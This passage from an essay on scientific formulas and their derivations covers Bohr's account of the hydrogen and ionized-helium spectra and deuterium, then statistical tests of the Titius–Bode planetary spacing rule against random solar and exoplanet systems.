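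We can test his account with modern densities. If the four causes were right, a planet's period in years would be a² times its density relative to the Earth's. This gives 6.5 years for Jupiter and 11 for Saturn, but their actual periods are 11.9 and 29.5 years. Newton's derivation avoids this problem because the planet's mass cancels in step 5 and its volume doesn't appear at all.

### Balmer's formula from Bohr's atom

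Balmer's formula had no derivation for 28 years. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr found one by starting from Ernest Rutherford's 1911 model of the atom, in which electrons circle a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus. Hydrogen has one electron.

According to the physics of the time, such an atom could not last, because a circling electron should give off light continuously, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. The theory also did not explain why all hydrogen atoms are the same size, since no combination of the electron's charge and mass gives a length. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, noted that combining them with h, the constant Max Planck had introduced in 1900 to explain the glow of hot bodies, gives a length of about the right size. In Planck's theory, matter emits light of frequency ν only in packets of energy hν.

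Bohr made three assumptions:

1. The electron can stay in certain orbits, which he called stationary states, without giving off light. Ordinary mechanics describes its motion there.
2. When the electron passes to a state of lower energy, the atom emits light of a single frequency ν, and hν equals the energy lost.
3. In the allowed orbits, the electron's mass times its speed times the radius (its angular momentum) is a whole number times h/2π.

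The derivation begins like the one for planets, because electrical attraction also follows an inverse-square law. An electron of charge e and mass mₑ moves in a circle of radius r, and the allowed orbits are numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

1. The attraction e²/r² keeps the electron on its circle, so mₑv²/r = e²/r².
2. By the third assumption, mₑvr = nh/2π. Solving this for v and putting it into the first equation gives r = n²h²/(4π²mₑe²).
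3. The energy needed to pull the electron right out of the atom is e²/2r, which becomes 2π²mₑe⁴/(n²h²).
4. If the electron drops from orbit m to a smaller orbit n, the energy released is (2π²mₑe⁴/h²) × (1/n² − 1/m²), and this equals hν.
5. Since ν = c/λ, where c is the speed of light, dividing by hc gives 1/λ = R × (1/n² − 1/m²), with R = 2π²mₑe⁴/(h³c).

This is Rydberg's formula, and setting n = 2 gives Balmer's. The whole numbers that Balmer found by trial now label orbits. The 4 in his formula is 2², because all the lines he knew come from electrons dropping to the second orbit.

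The derivation also gives the value of the constant. Bohr worked with frequencies, for which the constant is Rc. He took e = 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, e/mₑ = 5.31 × 10¹⁷ and h = 6.5 × 10⁻²⁷ in CGS units, and obtained 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second. The value measured from the hydrogen lines was 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second.

Balmer fitted his constant to the hydrogen lines and matched them to within 0.002%. Bohr's result was off by 6%, but none of the three numbers he used came from the hydrogen spectrum. Those numbers were also uncertain. Because physicists measured e and e/mₑ, the calculation involves e⁵ as well as h³, so an error of 1% in e changes the result by 5%. Bohr judged the agreement to be within the experimental errors, and he was right, since modern values give 3.2898 × 10¹⁵, which is within 0.06% of the value for hydrogen.

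The form of the law was less of an achievement, since Bohr already knew Balmer's formula and openly chose his assumptions with it in view. In a second version of the argument, he took the form of the hydrogen law as given and left the rule for the allowed orbits unknown, requiring only that for very large orbits the frequency of the light should match the number of orbits the electron completes per second, as in ordinary physics. This condition is enough to fix the constant.

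In units of Rc, an electron in orbit n has an orbital frequency of 2/n³. When it drops from orbit 2 to orbit 1, it emits light of frequency 0.75, which is far from its orbital frequency both before the drop (0.25) and after it (2). When it drops from orbit 100 to orbit 99, the light has a frequency of 2.03 millionths, which is close to the orbital frequencies of 2.00 millionths before the drop and 2.06 millionths after it.

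Bohr's atom also accounted for facts that the formula leaves out. The smallest orbit is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ cm across, about the size that other evidence gave for atoms, and removing the electron should take about 13 volts. The model also explained why laboratories had seen only 12 of Balmer's lines when astronomers had seen 33. The diameter of an orbit grows as n², so an atom in state 33 is more than a thousand times wider than normal. Such atoms fit without disturbing one another only in a gas at a pressure of about 0.02 mm of mercury. A glass tube of gas that thin gives too little light to show the lines, but a star has enough of it to make them visible.

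The historian of science Kragh (2013) recounts in *The many faces of the Bohr atom* that in 1965 radio astronomers detected hydrogen atoms in states numbered near 100, and that they have since been found in states up to 350. For the drop from state 110 to state 109, the formula predicts a wavelength of 6 centimetres, about 90,000 times that of Balmer's red line, and the 1965 observers found the line there.

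### The lines that belonged to helium

The hardest test of Bohr's theory came from a set of spectral lines that astronomers had wrongly explained with a formula that fitted them very well.

In October 1896 Williamina Fleming, who analysed photographic plates at Harvard College Observatory, measured six unfamiliar lines in the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (McEachern and Friedrich, 2024) traced the discovery to her logbook. The lines are nevertheless named after the observatory's director, Edward Pickering, who announced them within days and attributed them to an element unknown on Earth. Balmer's formula did not fit the lines, so Pickering devised one that did: λ = 4650 × m²/(m² − 4) − 1032, with m running from 5 to 10.

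That formula has two fitted decimal constants and misses the six measurements by at most 5 Å, or about 0.1%. The faintest of the six lines is at 4541 Å, but Fleming had put it at 4505 Å. The formula gives 4503.7 Å, so it had fitted a measurement error.

In 1897 Pickering changed his mind after finding that a single formula covers both the new lines and hydrogen's if half-integers are allowed alongside Balmer's whole numbers. The table uses Balmer's own constant of 3645.6 Å and one of the two sets of wavelengths that Pickering published that year.

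| m | Computed (Å) | Pickering's measurement (Å) | Computed minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5½ | 4201.1 | 4199.2 | +1.9 |
| 6½ | 4026.8 | 4027.1 | −0.3 |
| 7½ | 3924.7 | 3924.6 | +0.1 |
| 8½ | 3859.3 | 3858.7 | +0.6 |
| 9½ | 3814.7 | 3814.7 | 0.0 |

This fit uses no new constant, and it is closer than the fit to Huggins's measurements of hydrogen's own ultraviolet lines. Pickering concluded that the new lines also came from hydrogen.

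The attribution then seemed to pass a test on a new case. Rydberg reasoned from other elements that if these lines were hydrogen's, there should be another hydrogen series. Its first line would be at about 4687 Å, and astronomers found that a line close to this had already been recorded in certain stars. In a December 1913 lecture, translated in *The Theory of Spectra and Atomic Constitution* (Bohr, 1922), Bohr said that this success had removed nearly all doubt that the lines were hydrogen's.

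In 1912 the London spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced the lines on Earth by passing a heavy current through a mixture of hydrogen and helium. He called them hydrogen lines, although they did not appear in a tube containing only hydrogen, according to a history by the American Institute of Physics, *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*. He also saw another series that did not fit Rydberg's scheme, as Bohr pointed out in a letter to *Nature*, *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913).

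Bohr's theory had no room for half values, because the orbits of hydrogen are numbered in whole steps. He proposed that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The remaining electron circles a nucleus of charge 2e, so the attraction is 2e²/r². Carrying the 2 through the derivation multiplies the energies by 4:

1/λ = 4R × (1/n² − 1/m²) = R × (1/(n/2)² − 1/(m/2)²)

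The half-integers were whole numbers divided by 2, because people had assumed that the constant was hydrogen's. Pickering's series has n = 4. Rydberg's line at 4687 Å comes from the drop from orbit 4 to orbit 3, so it has n = 3, as does the series that had puzzled Fowler. Ordinary helium tubes don't show these lines because it takes a very strong discharge to remove an electron from enough atoms.

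At this point the two explanations fitted the known lines about equally well, because their formulas were nearly the same. Evan Evans, in Rutherford's laboratory, tried to tell which was right by experiment. He filled a tube with helium so pure that no hydrogen lines appeared, and still saw one of the disputed lines. Fowler was not convinced. He had found that the constant for these lines was 4.0016 times hydrogen's, rather than exactly 4 times. With a ratio of exactly 4, the strongest line would be at 4687.9 Å. He had measured it at 4685.98 Å, with an error of about 0.01 Å, so the difference was almost 200 times his error.

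Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. The nucleus and the electron circle their common centre of mass, as Jupiter and the Sun do, and allowing for this replaces the electron's mass in the formula for R with mₑ/(1 + mₑ/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and a helium nucleus about four times heavier again. The ratio of the two constants should therefore be

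4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7344) = 4.0016

Bohr could not have adjusted this correction to save the theory, because it follows from the same mechanics as the rest of the derivation and physicists already knew the masses from other experiments. A measured ratio of 4.003 would have counted against the theory. Fowler accepted the result, and Kragh reports that in 1914 Fowler reversed the calculation, using the spectra to find the mass of the hydrogen nucleus, and got 1,836 ± 12 electron masses.

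Good measurements were essential. McEachern and Friedrich calculated the ratio from Pickering's 1897 wavelengths and got 4.0010 from one of his sets and 4.0001 from the other. With those data, Bohr's uncorrected formula would have appeared to fit well, and the corrected one slightly less well.

The correction also provided a way to tell whether the disputed lines came from hydrogen or helium without relying on the purity of a gas. For even values of m, the helium formula gives lines at slightly shorter wavelengths than hydrogen's, by about 2 Å for the blue-green line and 2.7 Å for the red one. If the whole spectrum belonged to hydrogen, there would be no such pairs. Bohr predicted them in his December lecture and warned that they would be very hard to see. Astronomers eventually resolved them in the hottest stars, and in 1925 the astronomer Cecilia Payne called this a contribution to physics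 of the highest importance.

### Deuterium

Bohr's correction implies that Rydberg's constant depends slightly on the mass of the nucleus. If some hydrogen atoms had a heavier nucleus with the same charge, each line would have a faint companion at a slightly shorter wavelength. Bohr, who had been wondering about hydrogen of mass 3, realised this in late 1913. Kragh describes how Bohr and the spectroscopist Hans Marius Hansen looked for it without success.

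For a nucleus of mass 2, the companion line should be 1.8 Å from hydrogen's red line and 1.3 Å from its blue-green one. In 1932 Harold Urey, Ferdinand Brickwedde and George Murphy found companions within a few hundredths of an ångström of the calculated positions, and so discovered deuterium. Brickwedde also let liquid hydrogen evaporate until little was left, which should concentrate the heavier atoms, and the companion lines grew stronger relative to the ordinary ones. Rydberg's formula did not predict these companions, because its constant was a single measured number.

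### What Bohr had explained

Between 1925 and 1927 physicists replaced Bohr's model with quantum mechanics, in which an electron has no definite path. In the lowest state of hydrogen, the electron's orbital angular momentum is zero, not h/2π as Bohr's third assumption requires. But quantum mechanics gives exactly the same energies as Bohr's model, as the physicist Michael Fowler explains in his lecture notes on the period. So Balmer's formula survived, even though one of the three assumptions Bohr derived it from is false.

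Bohr's model had problems from the start. Rutherford wrote to Bohr that the electron would apparently have to know in advance where it was going to stop, in order to vibrate at the right frequency on the way. Despite years of effort, the model never worked for neutral helium, which has two electrons. Bohr himself denied that he was offering an explanation in the ordinary sense. In the December lecture, he said he was trying to connect the spectral laws with other properties of the elements that were just as inexplicable, and that he had said nothing about how or why an atom emits light.

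Like Kepler, Bohr reached the right formula from false premises. But Kepler chose the planets' densities to get the exponent he wanted, while Bohr used charges and masses that others had measured for other purposes. Bohr's theory also gave correct numbers for cases he had not used to build it.

It also matters which of his assumptions those cases tested. The helium ratio and the deuterium lines depend on how the energies vary with the charge and mass of the nucleus, and quantum mechanics kept that dependence along with the stationary states and the rule that hν equals the energy lost. None of these tests showed an electron moving in a circle. In 1924 Louis de Broglie obtained Bohr's third assumption in quite another way, by treating the electron as a wave and requiring a whole number of wavelengths to fit round the orbit. It is fair to say that by 1914 Bohr had explained why hydrogen's constant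 has the value it does and why helium's is 4.0016 times larger, but not what the electron is doing. (Philosophers disagree about how much of this deserves to be called explanation.)

### The many derivations of the Titius–Bode rule

The Titius–Bode rule has many proposed derivations. *Self-Organizing Systems in Planetary Physics* (2017) lists more than half a dozen kinds, including resonances that spread outwards from an early Jupiter, instabilities in a thin disk of gas, a principle of least action and standing waves in the young solar system. It concludes that no physical model yet explains the rule. The magazine *Astronomy* (2006) reported that so many people had proposed explanations that *Icarus*, a leading journal of planetary science, no longer accepted them.

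In the first part of *Titius-Bode laws in the solar system* (1994), the physicists François Graner and Bérengère Dubrulle argued that such derivations are so easy to find because most of them implicitly rely on the same two symmetries. The first is that the disk of gas and dust that formed the planets looks the same in every direction from the Sun. The second, called scale invariance, is that the disk has no preferred length, so its inner and outer parts obey the same equations after rescaling.

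They describe each place in the disk by x, the logarithm of its distance r from the Sun. Multiplying r by some factor adds a fixed amount to x, so the equations are the same at every x if they don't change when all distances grow by the same factor. Small disturbances in such a system form regular waves with crests equally spaced in x. Equal steps in x are equal ratios in r, so if planets form where the crests gather material, each will be a fixed number of times farther from the Sun than the last.

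This derivation doesn't depend on any particular force. In *Titius-Bode Laws in the Solar System. 2. Build Your Own Law from Disk Models*, Dubrulle and Graner (1994) pointed out that one can build endless models this way, whatever physics they contain. The rule is therefore of little use for choosing between theories of how the solar system formed. Deriving a formula from a mechanism is weak evidence for that mechanism if almost any other would produce the same formula.

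Scale invariance does not provide the rule's numbers either. If the waves have the form cos(kx), the ratio between neighbouring planets' distances is e^(2π/k), which is 2 for k = 9.1 and 1.7 for k = 11.8, but the symmetry does not determine k or the distance of the first planet. The rule is also not a pure geometric series. Because of the added 0.4, the ratio rises from 1.4 for Venus and the Earth to almost 2 beyond Saturn, whereas scale invariance would make it the same everywhere. These models therefore derive a simpler rule that happens to resemble Titius's.

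In *Dynamical Derivation of Bode's Law*, Bass and Del Popolo consider the Sun and two neighbouring planets, and ask when the outer planet's pull leaves the inner one on a repeating orbit. They conclude that the outer planet must be 1/√((3/2)^(2/3) − 1), or 1.795, times as far from the Sun as the inner one. They present this ratio as a universal constant for light planets and report that it agrees with the spacing of the asteroids, Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus. Here is the comparison for all neighbouring pairs out to Neptune.

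| Neighbours | Measured ratio | Miss of 1.795 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus | 1.87 | −4% |
| Venus, Earth | 1.38 | +30% |
| Earth, Mars | 1.52 | +18% |
| Mars, Ceres | 1.82 | −1% |
| Ceres, Jupiter | 1.88 | −4% |
| Jupiter, Saturn | 1.83 | −2% |
| Saturn, Uranus | 2.01 | −11% |
| Uranus, Neptune | 1.57 | +15% |

The three cited ratios are among the better ones, yet the one for Saturn and Uranus is still off by 11%. If the ratio is universal, moons should follow it too. *A quantum-like description of the planetary systems* gives average ratios of 1.73 for Jupiter's moons, 1.60 for Saturn's and 1.47 for Uranus's, so 1.795 is 22% too large for the moons of Uranus. The paper treats these ratios as roughly equal and ranks modern versions of the rule not far below Balmer's formula.

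The comparison with Balmer is much too generous to Titius–Bode. Rydberg's constant also changes from hydrogen to helium, and Kepler's from the Sun to Jupiter, but in both cases a theory gives the new value from a separately measured charge or mass. No known measurement of Uranus yields its ratio of 1.47. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius–Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (Krommydas and Scardigli, 2025) claims, on the basis of 32 systems, that the geometric pattern is common. Even if it is, one would still need to fit the ratio separately for each system.

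Some derivations number the planets' orbits with whole numbers, as Bohr did for electron orbits in the atom. Hermann and colleagues, in *Scale relativity and quantization of the solar system*, assign each planet a whole-number rank and acknowledge that allowing high ranks makes a good fit easy to get. For example, if distance grows as the square of the rank, as it does for Bohr's orbits, the distances for ranks 20 and 21 differ by only 10%, and any planet between them will be within about 5% of one of them. Bohr had no such choice of ranks, because his orbits had to be numbered consecutively from 1.

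### Checking a formula against axioms by machine

Computers can now do part of this checking. In *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, Cristina Cornelio, Sanjeeb Dash, Vernon Austel and colleagues (2023) described a system that joins symbolic regression to an automated theorem prover, a program that checks whether a statement follows logically from others. The user supplies measurements and axioms, statements the system takes as true. Symbolic regression proposes several short formulas that fit the measurements, and the prover tries to derive each one from the axioms. If a formula doesn't follow exactly, the system estimates how far it is from the one that does.

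The three test cases were Kepler's third law, Einstein's formula for the slowing of moving clocks, and Irving Langmuir's formula for the amount of gas that sticks to a surface. The axioms for Kepler's law were much the same as the steps of the two-body derivation: the definition of the centre of mass, the inverse-square law, the force needed for a circular orbit, and the condition that the two forces balance. The data came from the solar system, planets orbiting other stars, and pairs of stars.

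For planets of other stars, the search found a formula that includes the star's mass but not the planet's. It does not strictly follow from the axioms, which give the sum of the two masses, M + m, but the planets are so light that the difference is tiny. For pairs of stars, where both masses matter, the search found a formula containing almost exactly their sum. The theorem prover is most useful when several candidates fit a small set of data about equally well, because usually only one of them is close to a formula the axioms imply.

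However, the system depends on having the right axioms. In 1885 no known axioms implied Balmer's formula, so the system would have found no support for it, or for the Titius–Bode rule. The system can also derive a correct formula from false axioms. If someone had entered Kepler's four causes from the *Epitome*, the prover would have confirmed that the 3/2 power follows from them exactly.

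## Testing the planetary spacing rule against chance

No accepted theory implies the Titius–Bode rule, but the planets might still follow it too closely for luck to be the reason. To find out, we need a chance model, which is a stated way of generating planetary systems without the rule. The test then has four steps:

1. Draw a set of planetary distances at random from the chance model.
2. Fit the rule to them, with the same constants and exceptions that astronomers allow for the real planets.
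3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how many of the random systems fit at least as well as the real one.

Luck is a poor explanation for the rule's success if only one random system in a thousand fits it as well as ours does, but such a fit is not unusual if four hundred do.

How well the rule does against chance depends heavily on the chance model. Suppose nine planets are placed at random between 0.2 and 50 AU, with every AU equally likely. On average, only 0.24 of them will be no farther from the Sun than Mars, whereas the real Solar System has four. Almost any formula that crowds planets towards the Sun would beat this model. Now suppose that each doubling of distance is equally likely to contain a planet, so that as many fall between 1 and 2 AU as between 10 and 20 (a distribution called "uniform in log r", where r is distance). The average number out to Mars's distance rises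 to 3.3. If we also exclude systems with planets very close together, the random systems become more regular and the rule's advantage over them shrinks.

### From 700 to 1 down to even odds

In 1969 the statistician I. J. Good tested the rule against the model with equal chances per doubling of distance. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, recount that he counted the asteroid belt as a planet, left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and divided his result by 5 as a penalty for the omissions. His likelihood ratio was 300 to 700 in favour of the rule, meaning that the observed distances are 300 to 700 times more probable if the rule is real than under the chance model.

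The factor of 5 was a guess, and the right value depends on which exceptions astronomers would have accepted. There are 120 ways to leave out three bodies from ten. If astronomers would have accepted any of them, the fair penalty is nearer 120 than 5, which cuts Good's ratio to between 13 and 29. If they would have excused only bodies at the two ends of the sequence, there are just four ways to leave out three, and a penalty of 5 is about right. Nobody had written down in advance which exceptions would be acceptable, so we can't say which penalty is correct.

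Two years later another statistician, Bradley Efron, repeated Good's calculation with a different chance model. He considered only random systems in which each gap between neighbours is wider than the one before, as it is from Venus out to Neptune, and the ratio fell to 8 to 5.

Good's model gives a planet an equal chance of falling within each doubling of distance. When Hayes and Tremaine drew nine planets this way, the gaps widened all the way out in only 0.4% of the systems. So the Solar System looked remarkable to Good largely because its gaps widen, but many formulas produce widening gaps. The gaps would also widen if distances grew as the squares of the whole numbers, for instance. Once we take the widening for granted, very little evidence is left for the doubling. Efron also thought that the rule had far too much freedom, since it had three constants and three exceptions for ten points.

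In 1988 Bruce Conway and Richard Zelenka reused Efron's model, but left out only Pluto and calculated a more realistic penalty for doing so. Their ratio was about 1, so the distances are not evidence for or against the rule.

Hayes and Tremaine consider these two later analyses flawed because no physical principle requires the gaps to widen. Efron chose this property because the Titius–Bode rule implies it, so his chance model already included part of the rule. The full set of planets doesn't have the property. Mercury and Venus are 0.34 AU apart, while Venus and the Earth are 0.28 AU apart, and the gap between Neptune and Pluto is narrower than the one between Uranus and Neptune.

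### How exceptions improve a fit

The logician Charles Sanders Peirce, who had also worked as an astronomer, used the Titius–Bode rule in his lectures of 1898 as an example of fallacious reasoning. He had long warned against searching data for a pattern and then counting the same data as evidence for it. In an essay of 1883 he took the ages at death of the first five poets in a biographical dictionary: 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. In every case the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, as does the first digit raised to the power of the second. Nobody would expect the sixth poet's age to fit these patterns too. Peirce recommended naming the pattern before looking at the sample.

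Uranus and Ceres meet that demand, because Titius published the rule before anyone had discovered them. The chance that the rule matched both by luck depends on what counts as a match. The rule was already off by 5% for Mars and Saturn, so it seems fair to count anything within 5%. Beyond Mars, neighbouring distances predicted by the rule differ by a little less than a factor of 2, and the 5% margins cover about 15% of that range on a logarithmic scale. A body at a random distance therefore has about a 15% chance of matching, and the chance that both match is 0.15², or about 1 in 44.

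By 1930 Neptune and Pluto had brought the number of new bodies to four, and both had missed their places. The probability that at least two of four match by chance is 11%. If Pluto takes Neptune's place, there are three matches, and the probability of at least three is 1.2%, about nine times lower. Nobody could have thought of making this substitution until Pluto's distance was known. A fair comparison would let the random systems skip a place too.

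Allowing exceptions can make the formula fit data that have nothing to do with planets. *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition*, a short column about numerical laws, describes a 2003 experiment in which its author and the statistician Jim Zidek fitted Bode's formula to short sequences of numbers. Some sequences fitted extremely well. The gestation periods of ten mammals did so only after they left out the whale and the elephant, one of 45 pairs they could have left out.

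### Random solar systems with exceptions of their own

Wayne Hayes, a computer scientist, and Scott Tremaine, an astrophysicist, built a chance model that included some physics. They drew nine random distances between 0.2 and 50 AU, with equal probability for each doubling of distance, and discarded the whole system if any two neighbours were too close to be stable.

Their main measure of "too close" was the Hill radius, which is roughly the distance within which a planet's gravity outweighs the Sun's influence on nearby objects. For a planet of mass M at a distance r from the Sun it is

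r × (M / 3M☉)^(1/3)

where M☉ is the mass of the Sun. This comes to 7% of the planet's distance from the Sun for Jupiter and 1% for the Earth. Hayes and Tremaine gave each planet an exclusion zone of 1, 2, 4 or 8 Hill radii on either side and did not allow neighbouring zones to overlap. Other versions of the test took account of how elongated the orbits are, or kept neighbours at least as far apart as two planets of which the outer completes two orbits while the inner completes three. (The outer planet is then 1.31 times as far from the Sun.)

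They collected 4,096 random systems for each of nine criteria, one of which was no restriction at all. Here are five of them.

| Criterion | Random systems drawn for each one kept | Kept systems whose gaps always widen |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 Hill radius | 1.9 | 0.8% |
| 4 Hill radii | 19 | 4.5% |
| 1.31 times the inner planet's distance | 230 | 10.5% |
| 8 Hill radii | 2,820 | 11.7% |

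The last column shows how much more restrictive Efron's model was. Even among the systems that pass the strictest criterion, fewer than one in eight has the property he required of all of them.

They fitted each system with the Titius–Bode rule in the form a + b × cⁱ, where i numbers the planets and the constants a, b and c are all adjustable. They also allowed the random systems the same exceptions that astronomers had allowed the real one. A fit could ignore up to three planets, and it could insert one empty place in the widest gap, like the one between Mars and Jupiter. With nine planets, there is 1 way to ignore none, and there are 9 ways to ignore one, 36 to ignore two and 84 to ignore three. That makes 130 fits, or 260 when each is tried with and without the empty place. Reporting only the best of these makes an impressive match by luck much more likely. If the fits were independent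 and each had a 1% chance of looking good by luck, at least one would do so 93% of the time. The fits overlap a great deal, so the real figure is lower, but it is still far above 1%.

For the real Solar System, the best fit ignores Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and has an empty place between Mars and Jupiter. When all planets have equal exclusion zones, it is

a = 0.450 + 0.132 × 2.032ⁱ

This puts the six remaining planets within 4% of their true distances, but it puts Mercury 50% and Neptune 29% too far out. Setting the three constants uses up three of the six distances, so only three are left to test the rule, the same number as when Titius published it.

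Hayes and Tremaine ranked the Solar System among the random systems that had been allowed the same exceptions.

| Conditions | Random systems that fit better than the real one |
|---|---|
| No empty place, up to three planets ignored | about 15% to 70% |
| One empty place, up to three planets ignored | 4% or more |
| Asteroid belt counted as a planet, no exceptions | generally 2% to 10% |

Within each row, the percentage depends on the stability criterion and on how many planets the fit ignores. The Solar System generally became less exceptional as the criteria became stricter.

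Our planets fit the rule rather well compared with the random systems, but only when the fit includes the empty place. When the fit also ignores three planets, the Solar System's error score is 10 to 30 times smaller than the average for the random systems. A few badly fitting systems can raise that average a great deal, so it is a poor guide, even though the ratio sounds far more impressive than a place in the top 4%.

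Hayes and Tremaine also converted these ranks into likelihood ratios, using a formula of Efron's that reduces to 1/(6Q), where Q is the fraction of random systems that fit better. They called the formula rather arbitrary, but it allows a comparison with the earlier results. A rank of 4% gives a ratio of about 4, and 2% gives about 8. Reaching Good's ratio of 300 would require that at most 1 in 1,800 random systems fit better than the Solar System.

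They thought that even a ratio of 4 or 8 was too favourable to the rule. Astronomers had settled on one empty place and three excluded planets because these exceptions suited the Solar System, and another set might suit other systems better. This is a judgement, since they didn't try other sets, but some of their results support it. An empty place improved the fit in about 65% of all cases, and when the fit could ignore one planet, it most often dropped the innermost or the outermost, which are the positions of Mercury and Pluto. A planet at either end has only one neighbour to constrain its position, so it is more likely to depart from the rule.

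How they scattered the planets also made little difference. When they repeated the experiment with a distribution based on the likely density of the disk from which the planets formed, most of the results barely changed.

The exclusion zones explain why random systems fit at all. Suppose each planet has a zone that extends 25% of its distance from the Sun on either side, and that zones can't overlap. If the planets are packed as tightly as possible, each zone touches the next, so 1.25 times one planet's distance equals 0.75 times the next one's. Each planet is then 1.25/0.75, or 1.67, times as far out as the last. A minimum spacing is therefore enough to produce an exact geometric series when packing is tight, and an approximate one when it is looser. In the random systems, the fitted ratio c clustered between 1.5 and 1.8 when the fit included every planet, so Titius's ratio of 2 is not special.

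Hayes and Tremaine concluded that the rule's only significance is that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced. Their experiment only partly supports this, because their stability criteria were crude. They cited simulations suggesting that no minimum distance keeps a system of more than two planets stable forever, and that wider spacing only makes it last longer. They expected that simulating the orbits for several billion years and discarding the systems that broke up would leave systems about as regular as ours, but they had not run those simulations.

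### Planets of other stars

For two centuries the Solar System was the only planetary system on which anyone could test the rule. NASA's Kepler space telescope changed that by finding hundreds of systems with several planets. It detected planets by their transits, the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. The time between transits gives the planet's period, so astronomers usually write the rule in terms of periods:

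P = P₀ × αⁿ

where n counts the planets from the inside, and P₀ and α are fitted separately for each system. This "generalised" rule claims much less than Titius did. It has no added 0.4 and no special treatment for the first planet, and α can be anything.

Bovaird and Lineweaver (2013), in *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation*, fitted the generalised relation to 68 systems with at least four known planets. They picked out 31 systems, or parts of systems, that probably had no undiscovered planets between the known ones because there was little room for any. Of these, 29 followed the relation about as closely as the Solar System does, or more closely.

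Where a system fitted badly, Bovaird and Lineweaver assumed that some of its planets were undiscovered and inserted hypothetical ones in the gaps. To limit this freedom, they divided the improvement in fit by the number of planets inserted and kept the arrangement with the highest result. A hypothetical planet sits exactly on the fitted line, so it adds nothing to the error, and they did not count it as an extra constant either. Inserting planets is a hidden choice, although they explained it openly.

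In a test on the Solar System, the method puts Uranus and the asteroid belt back in the right places after both are removed from the data. This famous pair is an unusually favourable case. When every possible pair of bodies is removed in turn, the method restores the complete Solar System only 38% of the time, and for sets of three only 29% of the time.

The method predicted 141 new planets, 73 between known planets and 68 beyond the outermost. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched three and a half years of Kepler data for 97 of them, in 56 systems. They found five candidate planets near the predicted periods.

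| System | Predicted period (days) | Period found (days) |
|---|---|---|
| KOI-719 | 14 ± 2 | 15.8 |
| KOI-1336 | 26 ± 3 | 27.5 |
| KOI-1952 | 13 ± 2 | 13.3 |
| KOI-2722 | 16.8 ± 1 | 16.5 |
| KOI-2859 | 5.2 ± 0.3 | 5.4 |

Kepler would have missed most of the predicted planets even if they existed, so the 5% success rate is less dismal than it sounds. A planet whose orbit is slightly tilted never passes in front of its star as seen from Earth. Huang and Bakos estimated that about 33 of the 97 should transit, and some of those would be too small to detect. Even so, the number they found was below the range they expected, and they called the rule's predictive power questionable.

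The five successes are also weaker evidence than they look. In three of them, the planet lies between two known planets, and its orbit can be stable only if it is far enough from both. The planet is therefore likely to be near the middle of the gap, which is also where the rule puts it. These three would support the rule only if its predictions were shown to be more accurate than guessing the middle.

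Huang and Bakos also found a candidate planet that the rule had not predicted. The four known planets of KOI-733 followed the rule much more closely than those of the Solar System, so Bovaird and Lineweaver had predicted only a fifth planet beyond them, with a period of 36 days. The new candidate has a period of 15.1 days and orbits between the known planets. Including it raises the system's error score from 0.22 to 4.06 (the Solar System scores about 1). A system can therefore appear to follow the rule closely because one of its planets has not been detected.

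Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014), in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, responded to the low detection rate by estimating each system's tilt. They predicted 228 more planets in 151 systems and selected 77 that had a good chance of transiting. They expected observers to detect about 15% of these, or roughly 12 planets. The list was more useful to observers, but it was a weak test of the rule because about 65 of the 77 planets could go undetected without contradicting the prediction.

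### Are real systems more regular than random ones?

Two more recent studies compared exoplanet systems directly with random ones, and both found the real systems more regular. Lara, Cordero-Tercero and Allen (2020), in *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation*, took 27 systems with at least five planets, fitted the rule to the first four discovered in each, and checked whether it predicted the others. (If all the planets were announced together, they used the four with the shortest periods.) If the four planets did not fit a geometric series closely enough, they added empty places to the series until the fit was close enough. They counted a system as a success if the same places stayed empty as they added more planets to the fit and the predicted period was within 32% of the true one. The method succeeded for 21 of the 27 systems (78%), compared with 26% of random systems whose planets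 they drew independently from an exponentially increasing distribution.

A margin of 32% is generous. If neighboring places in a series are less than a factor of 1.94 apart, as they are in 18 of the 21 successes, every possible period is within 32% of one of them. A planet placed at random in these 21 series would miss the nearest place by roughly 13% on average, compared with 9.8% for the method's predictions. However, the random systems were tested with the same margin, so it can't explain why the real ones did three times as well.

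Krommydas and Scardigli compared their 32 systems with 4,000 random ones. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when the logarithms of the periods lie exactly on a straight line. R² averaged 0.966 for the real systems and 0.905 for the random ones. They described an R² of 0.95 or more as optimal agreement.

R² is a forgiving measure here, because any list of numbers in increasing order scores fairly high. Imagine five planets with periods of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days. They are evenly spaced, with ratios that fall from 1.5 to 1.2, so they don't form a geometric series at all. Yet their R² is 0.974, which is above the average for the real systems. (In the authors' favour, they also tried a formula in which distances grow roughly as squares, on the six systems where the geometric series did worst, and it did worse still in all six.)

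The chance model is also easy to beat. It draws periods uniformly in days rather than in the logarithm of the period. Five planets drawn this way have typical periods in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the ratio between neighbours tends to shrink from 2 for the innermost pair to 1.25 for the outermost. Real systems could fit the spacing rule better than these random ones merely because their ratios shrink less.

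Neither study required the random planets to keep a minimum distance from each other. Their results are therefore good evidence that planets do not settle independently of their neighbours, but Hayes and Tremaine's model already includes that dependence. Lara and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, attributing the difference to how planets form or influence one another. Showing that the spacing involves more than a minimum distance would require comparing the exoplanets with random systems that also have one.

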